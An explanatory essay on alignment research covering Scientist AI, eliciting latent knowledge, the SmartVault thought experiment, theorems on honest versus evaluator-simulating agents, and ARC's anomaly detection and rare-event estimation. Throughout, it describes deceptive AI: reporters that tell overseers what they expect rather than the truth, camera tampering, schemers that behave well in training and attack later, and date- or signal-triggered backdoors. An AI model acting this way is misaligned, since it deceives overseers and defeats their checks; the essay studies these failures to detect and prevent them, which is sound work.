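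Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. This is reasonable, but their proof assumes the limit on C, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could test whether R is small by training many Predictors and looking for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

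The theorem also doesn't cover several risks that matter for alignment research, including misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, and agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

Progress so far is mostly theoretical. The 2026 safety case sets requirements for the program that separates facts from claims, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for it. It proposes experiments to test its assumptions but reports no results from a trained Scientist AI. The project's support includes a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). NVIDIA also donated computing resources in July 2026, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

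LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed the numbers inside a model while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so the researchers discuss whether a model could detect them and work out that it is in training. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on a model's good behaviour in training. The experiments don't test the Scientist AI design.

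Even if the Predictor works, some of what it has learned might stay hidden. The Explainer has to put its hypotheses into words, and training penalises explanations with inconsistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues think this would expose much of the Predictor's reasoning, but they accept that the network could still hold beliefs that never appear in an explanation. They argue that their safety theorem doesn't require a full solution to this problem, because a hidden goal could do serious harm only by causing many coordinated errors. The strength of this argument depends on the case for R and C being small.

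## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and why do simple solutions fail?

The beliefs that might stay hidden inside a Scientist AI are an example of latent knowledge, which is information that a model has and uses but its supervisors can't observe or read from its outputs. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such information honestly. They wanted a method that would work however the model thinks. People usually call this problem ELK.

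If the problem of eliciting latent knowledge were solved, people could ask an AI agent whether its research result holds. Suppose an agent reports that a new model has passed an honesty test, and the agent's network contains the information that the model recognised the test. A reviewer might never find this in the transcripts. An honest answer from the agent would tell her to discard the result, even if she couldn't see how the model had recognised the test. This helps only with problems the agent has noticed. The agent in the Kirgis study that wrongly argued that no detector could exist may well have believed its argument.

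### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which has to protect a diamond from thieves. An AI system operates its doors, locks and other machinery as follows:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People watch predicted footage and rate how good it looks. Another model learns to predict their ratings.
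3. A search program tries many plans and carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the best rating.

Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. Suppose the search finds a plan that ends with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage looks perfect, so the plan gets a top rating. The search picks whatever leads to good footage, so this can happen even if no part of the system is designed to steal the diamond.

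More cameras would help for a while, but the search would then favour plans that produced misleading footage on every camera. Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid an arms race between sensors and the AI. They noticed that the predictor was unlikely to predict the footage after the tampering correctly unless its internal calculations represented the tampering. So they proposed adding a reporter, a part of the system that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

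In automated research, the finished paper plays the part of the footage, and the reviewers' approval plays the part of the rating.

### Why an honest and a dishonest reporter get the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so anyone watching can tell what happened. People answer questions about each case, and training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers. If this works, the reporter will also answer honestly in cases that people can't follow.

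Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every position in space. People think about the diamond's location in broader terms, such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" or "out of the country". An honest reporter would find the diamond's position in the predictor's calculations and convert it into one of these terms. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

Another possible reporter ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It takes only the footage and the plan, calculates what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. This is the human simulator. The two reporters compare as follows:

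| What happens | What the camera shows | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | No theft, so yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief puts up a picture, which falls down | The picture, then an empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera undetectably | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

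People can label every case correctly except the undetectable tampering, so developers leave cases like that out of the training data. Both reporters answer all the remaining cases correctly, so they get the same score, which is what training uses to adjust a network. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people, and those are the cases where people need the reporter.

Adding the difficult cases, labelled with people's best guesses, would make matters worse. If 10,000 examples included one theft that people had wrongly labelled "safe", the human simulator would match all 10,000 labels and the direct translator only 9,999. Christiano and colleagues think developers could reduce such errors, for example by training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong and by penalising only answers that are clearly wrong. They therefore assume perfect labels for most of their analysis,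 and the problem remains even then.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same argument to language models.

### How to break a proposal

Christiano and colleagues looked for a better training method by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker":

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes one way the predictor and the people might think, in which the method could fail.
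3. The builder describes the honest reporter that the method ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder either finds a flaw in the breaker's story or starts again with a new method.

The breaker wins only with a clear failure, in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and "knows" that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they argue that the existing counterexamples don't need one. If a predictor forecasts the footage correctly because its calculations include a fake diamond, it is hard to dispute that it knows the real one is gone.

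The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. This is a much stricter standard than engineers normally use, and it rules out methods that might work on every network anyone ever builds. Christiano and colleagues chose it because they feared that a method could work on human-level systems and then fail soon afterwards, with little time to find another. It also let them reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to test one. Christiano put the chance that a solution of this kind exists at perhaps 50%.

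Christiano and colleagues also require that a solution use only slightly more computation than ordinary training. If an honest system took far more computation to train, less careful developers would presumably build an ordinary one instead. Several of the counterexamples below depend on this limit on computation.

### Better-informed evaluators

One proposal is to have the labels come from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then reports what she did. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. She thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The viewers check 12, 17 and 90, find nothing, and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copied their conclusion would now be marked wrong, because it contradicts her label.

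The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gets every training example right, but it still fails if a more capable AI tampers with the camera through an effect in its transistors that no human understands.

People could then use AI assistants to learn about transistors and anything else the predictor knows. Debate and recursive reward modelling, the oversight methods that break a judgement into easier pieces, are meant to produce such assistants safely. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods succeed. But acquiring knowledge by training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than acquiring it through science that people can follow. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and a model that could also explain why each protein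 folds as it does might take far more resources to train. With limited resources, people and their assistants could end up knowing less than the predictor, and a reporter that simulated people with assistants would miss whatever they missed.

This matters for automated alignment research because many plans for checking that research rely on assistants. Assistants can still help, since a reporter that simulates a well-informed person is wrong less often than one that simulates an ignorant person. But at some point they may stop helping, and people might not notice.

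### When the machine has no concept of a diamond

People might be able to adopt the predictor's knowledge directly, which would save them the work of rediscovering it. In a speculative method called imitative generalisation, a program searches for the changes to people's understanding of the world that would best help them predict the footage. People then use this improved understanding to label difficult cases.

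The picture of the world that best predicts footage might not include diamonds. It could consist entirely of atoms, or of patterns that no human has a word for. People using it could predict what the camera would show, but not say whether the diamond was in the room. An ontology is the set of things that a picture of the world contains, and Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the machine's concepts to human ones "ontology identification". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes this matching as the core difficulty.

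Some questions can still be answered despite such a mismatch. If a man asks whether he is sitting on the same chair as a minute ago, a machine that represents only constantly changing physical fields should still answer yes, or no if somebody has secretly swapped the chair for an identical one. The words have a clear meaning in both cases, and the difficulty is finding the calculation in the machine that corresponds to them.

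Other human concepts may not correspond to anything. People once thought that miasma, a kind of bad air, caused disease. A machine that knew about viruses couldn't give a straightforward answer if asked whether there was miasma at a party where ten people fell ill. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count this as a failure of ELK, because they restrict the problem to questions with an unambiguous answer.

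That restriction limits how much a solution would help alignment research. "Did you run this experiment more than once and report the best result?" is about as clear as the question about the diamond. "Is this model scheming?" may be clear for some models, but it could be more like the question about miasma if future systems have motives that don't fit the concept of scheming. People would also still have to judge whether twenty test results justify deploying a model, though the reporter would give them much better information about the tests.

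### Penalising the human simulator

Since better labels don't seem to be enough, the remaining proposals focus on how a reporter arrives at its answers. They would add a penalty to the training score, chosen to be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

Penalising complexity is a natural way to discourage the human simulator, but it stops working once the predictor is large enough. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping grows with the predictor and the model of people doesn't, so the direct translator eventually becomes the more complex of the two.

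Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. They imagine people who live in this world and can't see individual cells. These people talk about objects, such as one that moves diagonally, which is really a pattern of five cells. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern for every object, while the human simulator has to store only people's rules of thumb about how objects behave. If each object consisted of a million cells, the stored patterns would grow in proportion, but the rules of thumb would hardly need to change.

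Penalising computation looks more promising, because the human simulator has to compute what a person would make of the whole scene to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up something the predictor has already calculated. The penalty could still favour the human simulator if looking up the answer means combining trillions of facts, which could take longer than simulating a person. But the human simulator would be slow if the training cases required people to solve very hard puzzles to understand the footage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that somebody might find cases hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

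A related approach penalizes reporters that need the end of the predictor's calculation. The predictor presumably works out that a thief takes the diamond before it works out what the footage will look like, so the direct translator can answer earlier than the human simulator, which needs the footage. The breaker replies with a thief who disables the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, a reporter can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet settled whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can determine either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so will sometimes finish earlier than an honest one.

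### Checking answers against each other

A human simulator treats each case separately, so its answers might be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a thief will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. People think the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Some plans include an odd pattern of memory use, which people can see but consider harmless. The predictor has learned that this pattern raises the chance of tampering to 49%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time in plans that include it.

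A human simulator's answers have to explain why the diamond looks safe so often. People consider a successful defence and tampering equally likely, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of these plans. It almost never reports both together, though if they were independent, both would occur in about 6% of the plans. The direct translator reports tampering in 49%, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected for independent events. A training program could penalise reporters that report the two together much less often than chance predicts.

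The breaker responds with a reporter that adjusts its answers to pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. It is less clear whether cheating takes less computation than honesty. The cheating reporter has to identify which of people's beliefs are mistaken, but it might learn this from a medium-sized model of the world, with a fraction of the computation needed to translate the full predictor. They describe this argument as far from conclusive, so consistency checks remain one of the more hopeful ideas in the report.

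If they had to use a powerful AI immediately, they would also train many reporters instead, with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if even one of them reported tampering. A human simulator would not be expected to report tampering that people couldn't see, so a single warning would deserve attention. They thought this might well work in simple cases, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to plan and learn internally.

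### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, invited others to join the game in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

A proposal could win a prize if it survived the counterexamples ARC had already listed, even if it didn't solve the problem. ARC then described new counterexamples that defeated the main families of prize-winning ideas.

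The most popular idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI, for instance by helping it to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers contain more information about that state than guesses about what people believe. But a reporter can also pass on information without answering honestly. For example, if nobody can check what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter could use made-up answers about it as a code. These answers would be very useful to the other AI, but people would learn nothing true from them.

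Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. Almost the same thing happens to the diamond in the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator's answers barely change, while the human simulator's answer changes abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty would be a good way to catch the human simulator if the predictor always represented similar situations in similar ways. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. Even an honest reporter would then have to change its answers suddenly.

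Several people suggested training many reporters and keeping those that agreed. The Alignment Research Center replied that this helps only if some of them are already honest. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will agree with one another.

ARC was pleased with the quality of the proposals, but found that most explored approaches it had already considered. This is reasonable evidence that no easy worst-case solution had been overlooked. It is much weaker evidence about whether the ideas would work on real networks, because each counterexample only had to be possible. ARC then moved on to a different approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

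### Honesty and truth in a diagram

The 2021 report relies on informal arguments and does not define "honest" or "knows" exactly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define these terms and prove results from the definitions.

Causal influence diagrams show what affects what when somebody makes a decision. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for scores. An arrow from a fact to a square means the decision-maker knows that fact. An arrow from a fact to a diamond means the score depends on it.

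In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, so the diagram has arrows from these measurements to its answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly. The developers can score an answer about temperature by comparing it with the measurement. They can't do this for sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score, and this missing arrow is the formal version of the ELK problem.

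The diagrams also represent changes in circumstances. The AI might receive reports from a hotter country, where the average temperature is 20°C instead of 10°C, or the wind gauge might jam and always show no wind. Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" if it makes the best possible decision under every such change. If the score depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent that learns of the jam will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from its other information.

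An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess, that is, if the agent gives no other answer a higher probability. For a question about a fact Y, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes) for every other answer y′

where P stands for the agent's own probabilities. A football referee who trusts an assistant with a 99% accuracy rate will sometimes give a wrong decision honestly. Another referee might wrongly believe that his assistants have taken bribes. If he ignores their correct reports and makes a bad call, he is still honest.

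This definition is not demanding enough for a safety assessment. An agent that considers its result 51% likely to hold and one that considers it 99% likely would both honestly answer "yes", but a reviewer would also want to know the probability. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models usually make plain assertions, and they note that other definitions are possible.

The first, encouraging result is that honesty and truthfulness coincide when an agent is capable enough and has enough information to settle a question, because its best guess will then always be true. More generally, an agent rewarded for true answers does best by always giving its best guess, so developers who could check every answer could reward honesty by rewarding truth. The remaining theorems concern evaluators who can't check every answer.

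### The two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct, using code labeled by a human engineer. Later the agent has to judge code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. It could have learned to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts the engineer's answer an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator could be a program or another AI instead of a person.

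Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest and simulates the evaluator. For example, suppose the engineer always approves code with a certain kind of memory error. The agent scores a point for calling that code "correct" and nothing for calling it "incorrect", so the best-scoring answer is one it believes to be false. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 5% of programs at random, the agent's best guess about the label is still the truth.

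The theorem is less drastic than it sounds, because it counts an agent as honest only if the agent answers every question honestly. A single predictable mistake by the evaluator therefore disqualifies an agent that always chooses the best-scoring answer. A real agent, which doesn't score perfectly, might miss a rare mistake and still answer honestly. But predictable mistakes are common wherever people share a blind spot.

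Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result in the paper's title, applies when an engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make at least one in some other situation. In that case, if the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals that an agent might learn:

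- U gives 1 point for the answer most likely to be true, and 0 otherwise.
- Ũ gives 1 point for the answer the evaluator would give, and 0 otherwise.

As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers earn full points under both U and Ũ. An agent that always pursues Ũ therefore gets a perfect score on U throughout training, and a method that accepts any agent with a perfect score may accept this one. When the agent is later asked about code that would fool the engineer, it gives the engineer's wrong answer.

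### What the theorem leaves open

Under Theorem 5.2, training may produce an evaluation simulator, but it won't necessarily do so. The theorem gives no probability for that outcome, and an honest agent also passes training perfectly. "Impossibility" here means that developers can't be certain of getting honesty from this kind of training. The paper doesn't claim that nobody can ever elicit latent knowledge, though its title could easily give that impression.

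Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Their theorem follows quickly if a method is indifferent among all agents that do perfectly in training, because an evaluation simulator is one such agent. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that developers can't get a guarantee by collecting more correct labels of the same kind. They need some reason to think their method favours honest agents over equally successful dishonest ones.

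The penalties in the 2021 report were attempts to supply such a reason. The theorem doesn't cover them because it is about training that depends only on what the agent does, and the penalties depend on how the reporter calculates its answers. The counterexamples to those penalties are still valid, but they show only that each penalty fails in some imaginable case. Methods that use a model's internals in other ways also haven't been ruled out, and Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability tools to give feedback during training.

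The model makes part of the problem easier than it is in reality by assuming that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same set of facts. This removes the mismatch of concepts that worried Christiano and colleagues most. An impossibility result is stronger if it holds even under this generous assumption, but the encouraging result about honesty and truth is weaker, because it's unclear what an honest answer would be when the question doesn't correspond to anything in the agent's picture of the world.

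The encouraging result and Theorem 5.1 also assume that the agent's answers affect nothing except its score. This assumption is reasonable for a weather reporter but fits an automated alignment researcher badly, because people may deploy the next system based on the researcher's answers.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, and name Scientist AI as an example. Bengio and colleagues would presumably reply that their training isn't indifferent in the required sense, because it treats what people say as claims to explain. This approach might well favour the truth over the evaluator's opinion, but the theorem can't show whether it does.

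### Might honesty come naturally?

Among networks with a perfect score, real training strongly favours some over others, and it might favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the easiest way for a network to answer a question is to use what it has already worked out. They also report that people who are optimistic about alignment often assume something like this will happen, even for very capable systems. Language models learn from human text, so they may share enough human concepts for the translation to be short.

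They also learn from the same text what people tend to believe. A network that already contains a good model of human opinion can reuse it rather than build a human simulator from nothing. Evaluators' predictable mistakes would push the network further towards simulating them. Sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, looks like the behaviour of a human simulator, but it may only show that people gave higher ratings to answers they agreed with. So we can't infer from it what a model would do after training on careful, correct labels.

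According to ARC, another common view among machine-learning researchers is that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. When a predictor is simple, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. As the predictor gradually improves, the reporter needs only small corrections to keep up, whereas switching to simulating people would be a big change. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way of making predictions alongside the old one. The reporter then has to learn a second translation from scratch, and simulating people might be easier. The reporter could end up being honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

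These arguments can't settle which tendency is stronger, but experiments could provide evidence. Friedl and colleagues call for studies of how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones, and for tests on models with deliberately hidden knowledge. Their code example suggests one possible experiment. Researchers would collect programs whose bugs they knew about and have an engineer label them under time pressure. They would train a model only on the programs she labelled correctly, then test it on the ones she got wrong. An honest model would report the bugs, while an evaluation simulator would repeat her mistakes.

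The researchers would also have to check that the model knew about the bugs. If it called a faulty program correct but correctly predicted which input would crash it, that would be good evidence of dishonesty in the sense used here. If it couldn't predict the crash, it might have missed the bug. Even if the model reported every bug, there would still be some doubt about more capable systems, because the researchers could include only bugs that somebody had already found.

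## What became of the theoretical search for a solution?

After the 2022 prize, ARC turned from training an honest reporter to studying why a predictor makes the forecasts it does. In ordinary cases, a predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay on camera because the diamond really stays in the vault. If a program could find that reason inside the network, it could also detect when the same forecast had a different cause, without anyone having to question the network. By 2026 this plan had led ARC to the seemingly remote problem of predicting the average output of networks with random weights.

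### Flagging a good picture with an unusual cause

ARC calls the original plan mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose a predictor with a detailed model of physics forecasts an unchanging picture because the diamond's atoms stay put and reflect light in the same way from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies because the atoms didn't stay put.

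Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method would look for unusual processing, so it might catch a scheming model that gives honest answers in training and false ones later, even if the later questions look perfectly normal. The Alignment Research Center proposed the following procedure:

1. Developers collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and almost always is.
2. A program explains these appearances in terms of mechanisms in the network, and works out how much each mechanism contributes.
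3. The developers choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of these cases that tampering could explain.
4. For a new case, the program looks for a set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the original cases but doesn't explain this one. If it finds such a set, it raises an alarm.

With ε at 0.5% and some invented shares, the procedure gives these results:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of original cases | Share explained without this mechanism | Alarm? |
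|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | 3% | No |
| The usual locks stop a thief | 2.7% | 97.3% | No |
| An unusual defence stops a thief | 0.2% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.1% | 99.9% | Yes |

The procedure catches the tampering, but it also raises an alarm about a good defence. Developers who knew the shares this precisely could set ε to 0.15% and avoid the false alarm. But no value of ε would help with a defence that never occurred in the original cases, and people want very capable AI partly because it might find solutions nobody has seen.

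ARC suggested using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence works, the diamond's safety explains both the picture and the plate's reading, but a thief has to fake each separately. A program might therefore look for a common cause of the two readings. ARC set this idea aside until it had a clearer notion of what an explanation is.

### Arguments that new information can overturn

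ARC wanted to use heuristic arguments because nobody expects to prove much about something as complicated as a large network. These arguments start from default assumptions and give an estimate that later information can change. The main default is the presumption of independence. Unless two events have a known connection, the chance of both is assumed to be the product of their separate chances. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described the problem of making such reasoning precise in a 2022 paper. Filan (2023), who interviewed Xu about it, explains that they hoped solving this problem would let them define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

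Mathematicians already reason like this about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, about 1 number in 190 would begin a pair. But they aren't quite independent, because if n is odd then n + 2 is odd too. Allowing for this and similar facts about division by 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate by about a third, to 1 in 145. From the same argument, mathematicians also expect that the pairs never run out, though nobody has proved it.

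ARC's work relies on a stronger belief, which it calls the no-coincidence principle. If a calculation gives a result that a simple heuristic argument wouldn't predict, the result should have a structural explanation not much longer than its description. If this is true of neural networks, there might be a short explanation of why a model appears honest in every test, whether or not it is.

### A former researcher's objections

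David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he became sceptical of its plans. He then published three posts about the obstacles to those plans, which ARC recommended to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside a network. If a model writes "Obama" after "Barack", the reason lies in American history, and the program has to accept the connection as a fact about the training text. But a program that is allowed to accept facts without explaining them might also accept "this model behaves well when people ask it to", which is what developers need explained.

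ARC planned to give the program a limited amount of computation and a score that would direct it to the important explanations. Matolcsi saw no way to design the score. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program rewarded for better explanations might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the deception.

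Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, also expects constant false alarms. In his example, a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI defeats them with a swarm of its own. He doubts that any method could treat this as the normal reason for the diamond to be safe and still treat tampering as abnormal. Others at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but thought the cases would have to be quite outlandish. Matolcsi feared that a new type of drill might be enough to cause one. Neither side could test its view because there was no working algorithm.

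ARC also suggested telling the two apart with a program that removes parts of the AI's plan and checks whether the predicted camera pictures still match. If the AI carries out only half of an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but every camera will show that it has gone. Half of a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one showing a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this clever, but ARC had no answer to one case. The test would wrongly flag an AI that was protecting the cameras from a thief, because removing half of its actions would leave half of the cameras unprotected.

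His objection about scheming seems the hardest to answer. A schemer that behaves well in training and attacks later may do both for the same reason, to gain power. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to avoid false alarms, it may also cover the attack.

In 2025 one of ARC's researchers hoped to put off the problem of unexplained facts, but after more discussion accepted that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it. In 2026 ARC set a bolder goal, which is to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system and take as given only facts about the data that come from outside. For example, it would have to derive, rather than observe, how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. "The model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts shouldn't take it as given. ARC also dropped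 the score for important explanations, and hopes instead to learn a single explanation, about as large as the network, that helps to answer most questions about the network.

This position is clearer, and ARC considers it easier to refute, but it doesn't solve the robot swarm problem. ARC also accepts that if an aligned AI builds another AI, the method doesn't guarantee that the new one will be aligned, which matters for automated research. ARC would try to give automated researchers good techniques, as it does for human researchers, so each new AI would still need its own evidence of alignment.

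### Failures too rare to see

ARC also wanted to use explanations to estimate the chance of rare disasters. Developers who run 10,000 tests and see no failure can't tell whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests with earlier dates would never show the failure, but the network would have to contain a way to recognise the date.

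A heuristic argument might break a rare event into less rare parts. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance that a prompt has all three is 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue, in which case the real chance could be thousands of times higher. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) points out that this connection is a fact about the people who write prompts, so studying the network won't necessarily reveal it.

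A schemer could also choose a signal that nobody can produce in advance. In Christiano's example, it behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number, which nobody yet has the computing power to find. Any estimate made beforehand would put the chance of seeing them at practically zero. ARC acknowledges this problem.

In early experiments on language models with one to four layers, a simple method based loosely on the presumption of independence did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that picks inputs likely to trigger the rare event and then corrects the estimate for that selection. Matolcsi also notes that developers could try to extract the schemer's own estimate of when its signal will come, but that would bring back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

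### Calculating instead of sampling

Since about 2025, ARC has worked on a narrower claim, the matching sampling principle. People normally estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and taking the mean. According to the principle, for any network design and any level of precision, some other method does at least as well with the same amount of computation, on average across networks with random weights, and does so without assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones it has seen. ARC calls such methods mechanistic, although Michael Winer, a researcher there, admits in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has a clear definition of the word.

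The simplest case is a single unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input X follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), calculus gives the average output directly:

E[max(X, 0)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The variance of the output is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so the mean of 100 random samples has a standard error of √(0.341/100), or about 0.058. Reducing this error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples.

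Winer uses a problem about prime factors to show how the two approaches differ. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to −40. Sampling gives an estimate of −0.04, on the assumption that the other billion numbers are like these. The mechanistic estimate is −40 divided by 2³⁰, presuming that the other scores cancel out. That is almost exactly zero, which is much closer to the truth. The mechanistic estimate would be badly wrong if the scores had some hidden pattern, but ARC is betting that somebody could then point out the pattern and correct the estimate.

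A mechanistic method suits the problem of deception because it never relies on a model, or any part of it, behaving the same way outside tests as it did in them.

### Through a whole network

In a network with several layers, each unit receives a mixture of the outputs of earlier units, which no longer follow a normal distribution. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, describes a distribution by a series of numbers called cumulants. The lowest orders are the means and the covariances, which measure how quantities vary together. The higher orders measure how far the distribution is from normal, and for a normal distribution they are all zero. The method works as follows:

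1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known.
2. At each layer, it uses the network's weights to calculate the cumulants of every weighted sum.
3. It approximates the effect of setting negative values to zero by a series, and uses this to calculate the cumulants of the outputs. It drops cumulants above a chosen order K.
4. At the last layer, it reports the means.

A small example shows why the higher orders matter. If two of the units above have independent inputs, and the difference between their outputs passes through a third unit, the exact average output is 0.282. Treating the difference as normal gives 0.329, which is 17% too high. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. But if 50 such pairs feed into the third unit, the normal approximation is off by only about 0.1%, because a sum of many independent parts is close to normal. The method therefore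 works best on wide networks, which have many units in each layer.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove a version of this for simple layered networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions in the units. If n is the width and ε now stands for the allowed error, then for small enough errors the computing times grow as follows:

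- sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε²
- cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε²

So calculation must outperform sampling if the network is wide enough. In experiments at width 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code takes longer to run than the counts suggest.

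The result on rare events is the most directly relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples take. That many samples can't usefully estimate the probability of events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The method had a typical error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

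### From random networks to trained ones

A network with random weights has no goals or knowledge, so it can't deceive anyone. Training gives the weights the structure that makes a model useful or dangerous, but it also breaks the assumptions behind the calculation. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to copy another, the method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this was because the weights were partly trained.

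ARC hopes to record structure as training creates it and use the record to correct the estimates. Developers would then estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train it until the estimate was very small. ARC thinks it has to watch the training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals how it works. Having to watch the training would be awkward for a company that only further trains an old base model. Winer describes ARC's thinking about structure as half-baked, and says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. He adds that continued failure to find an example it does understand would be "a huge red flag".

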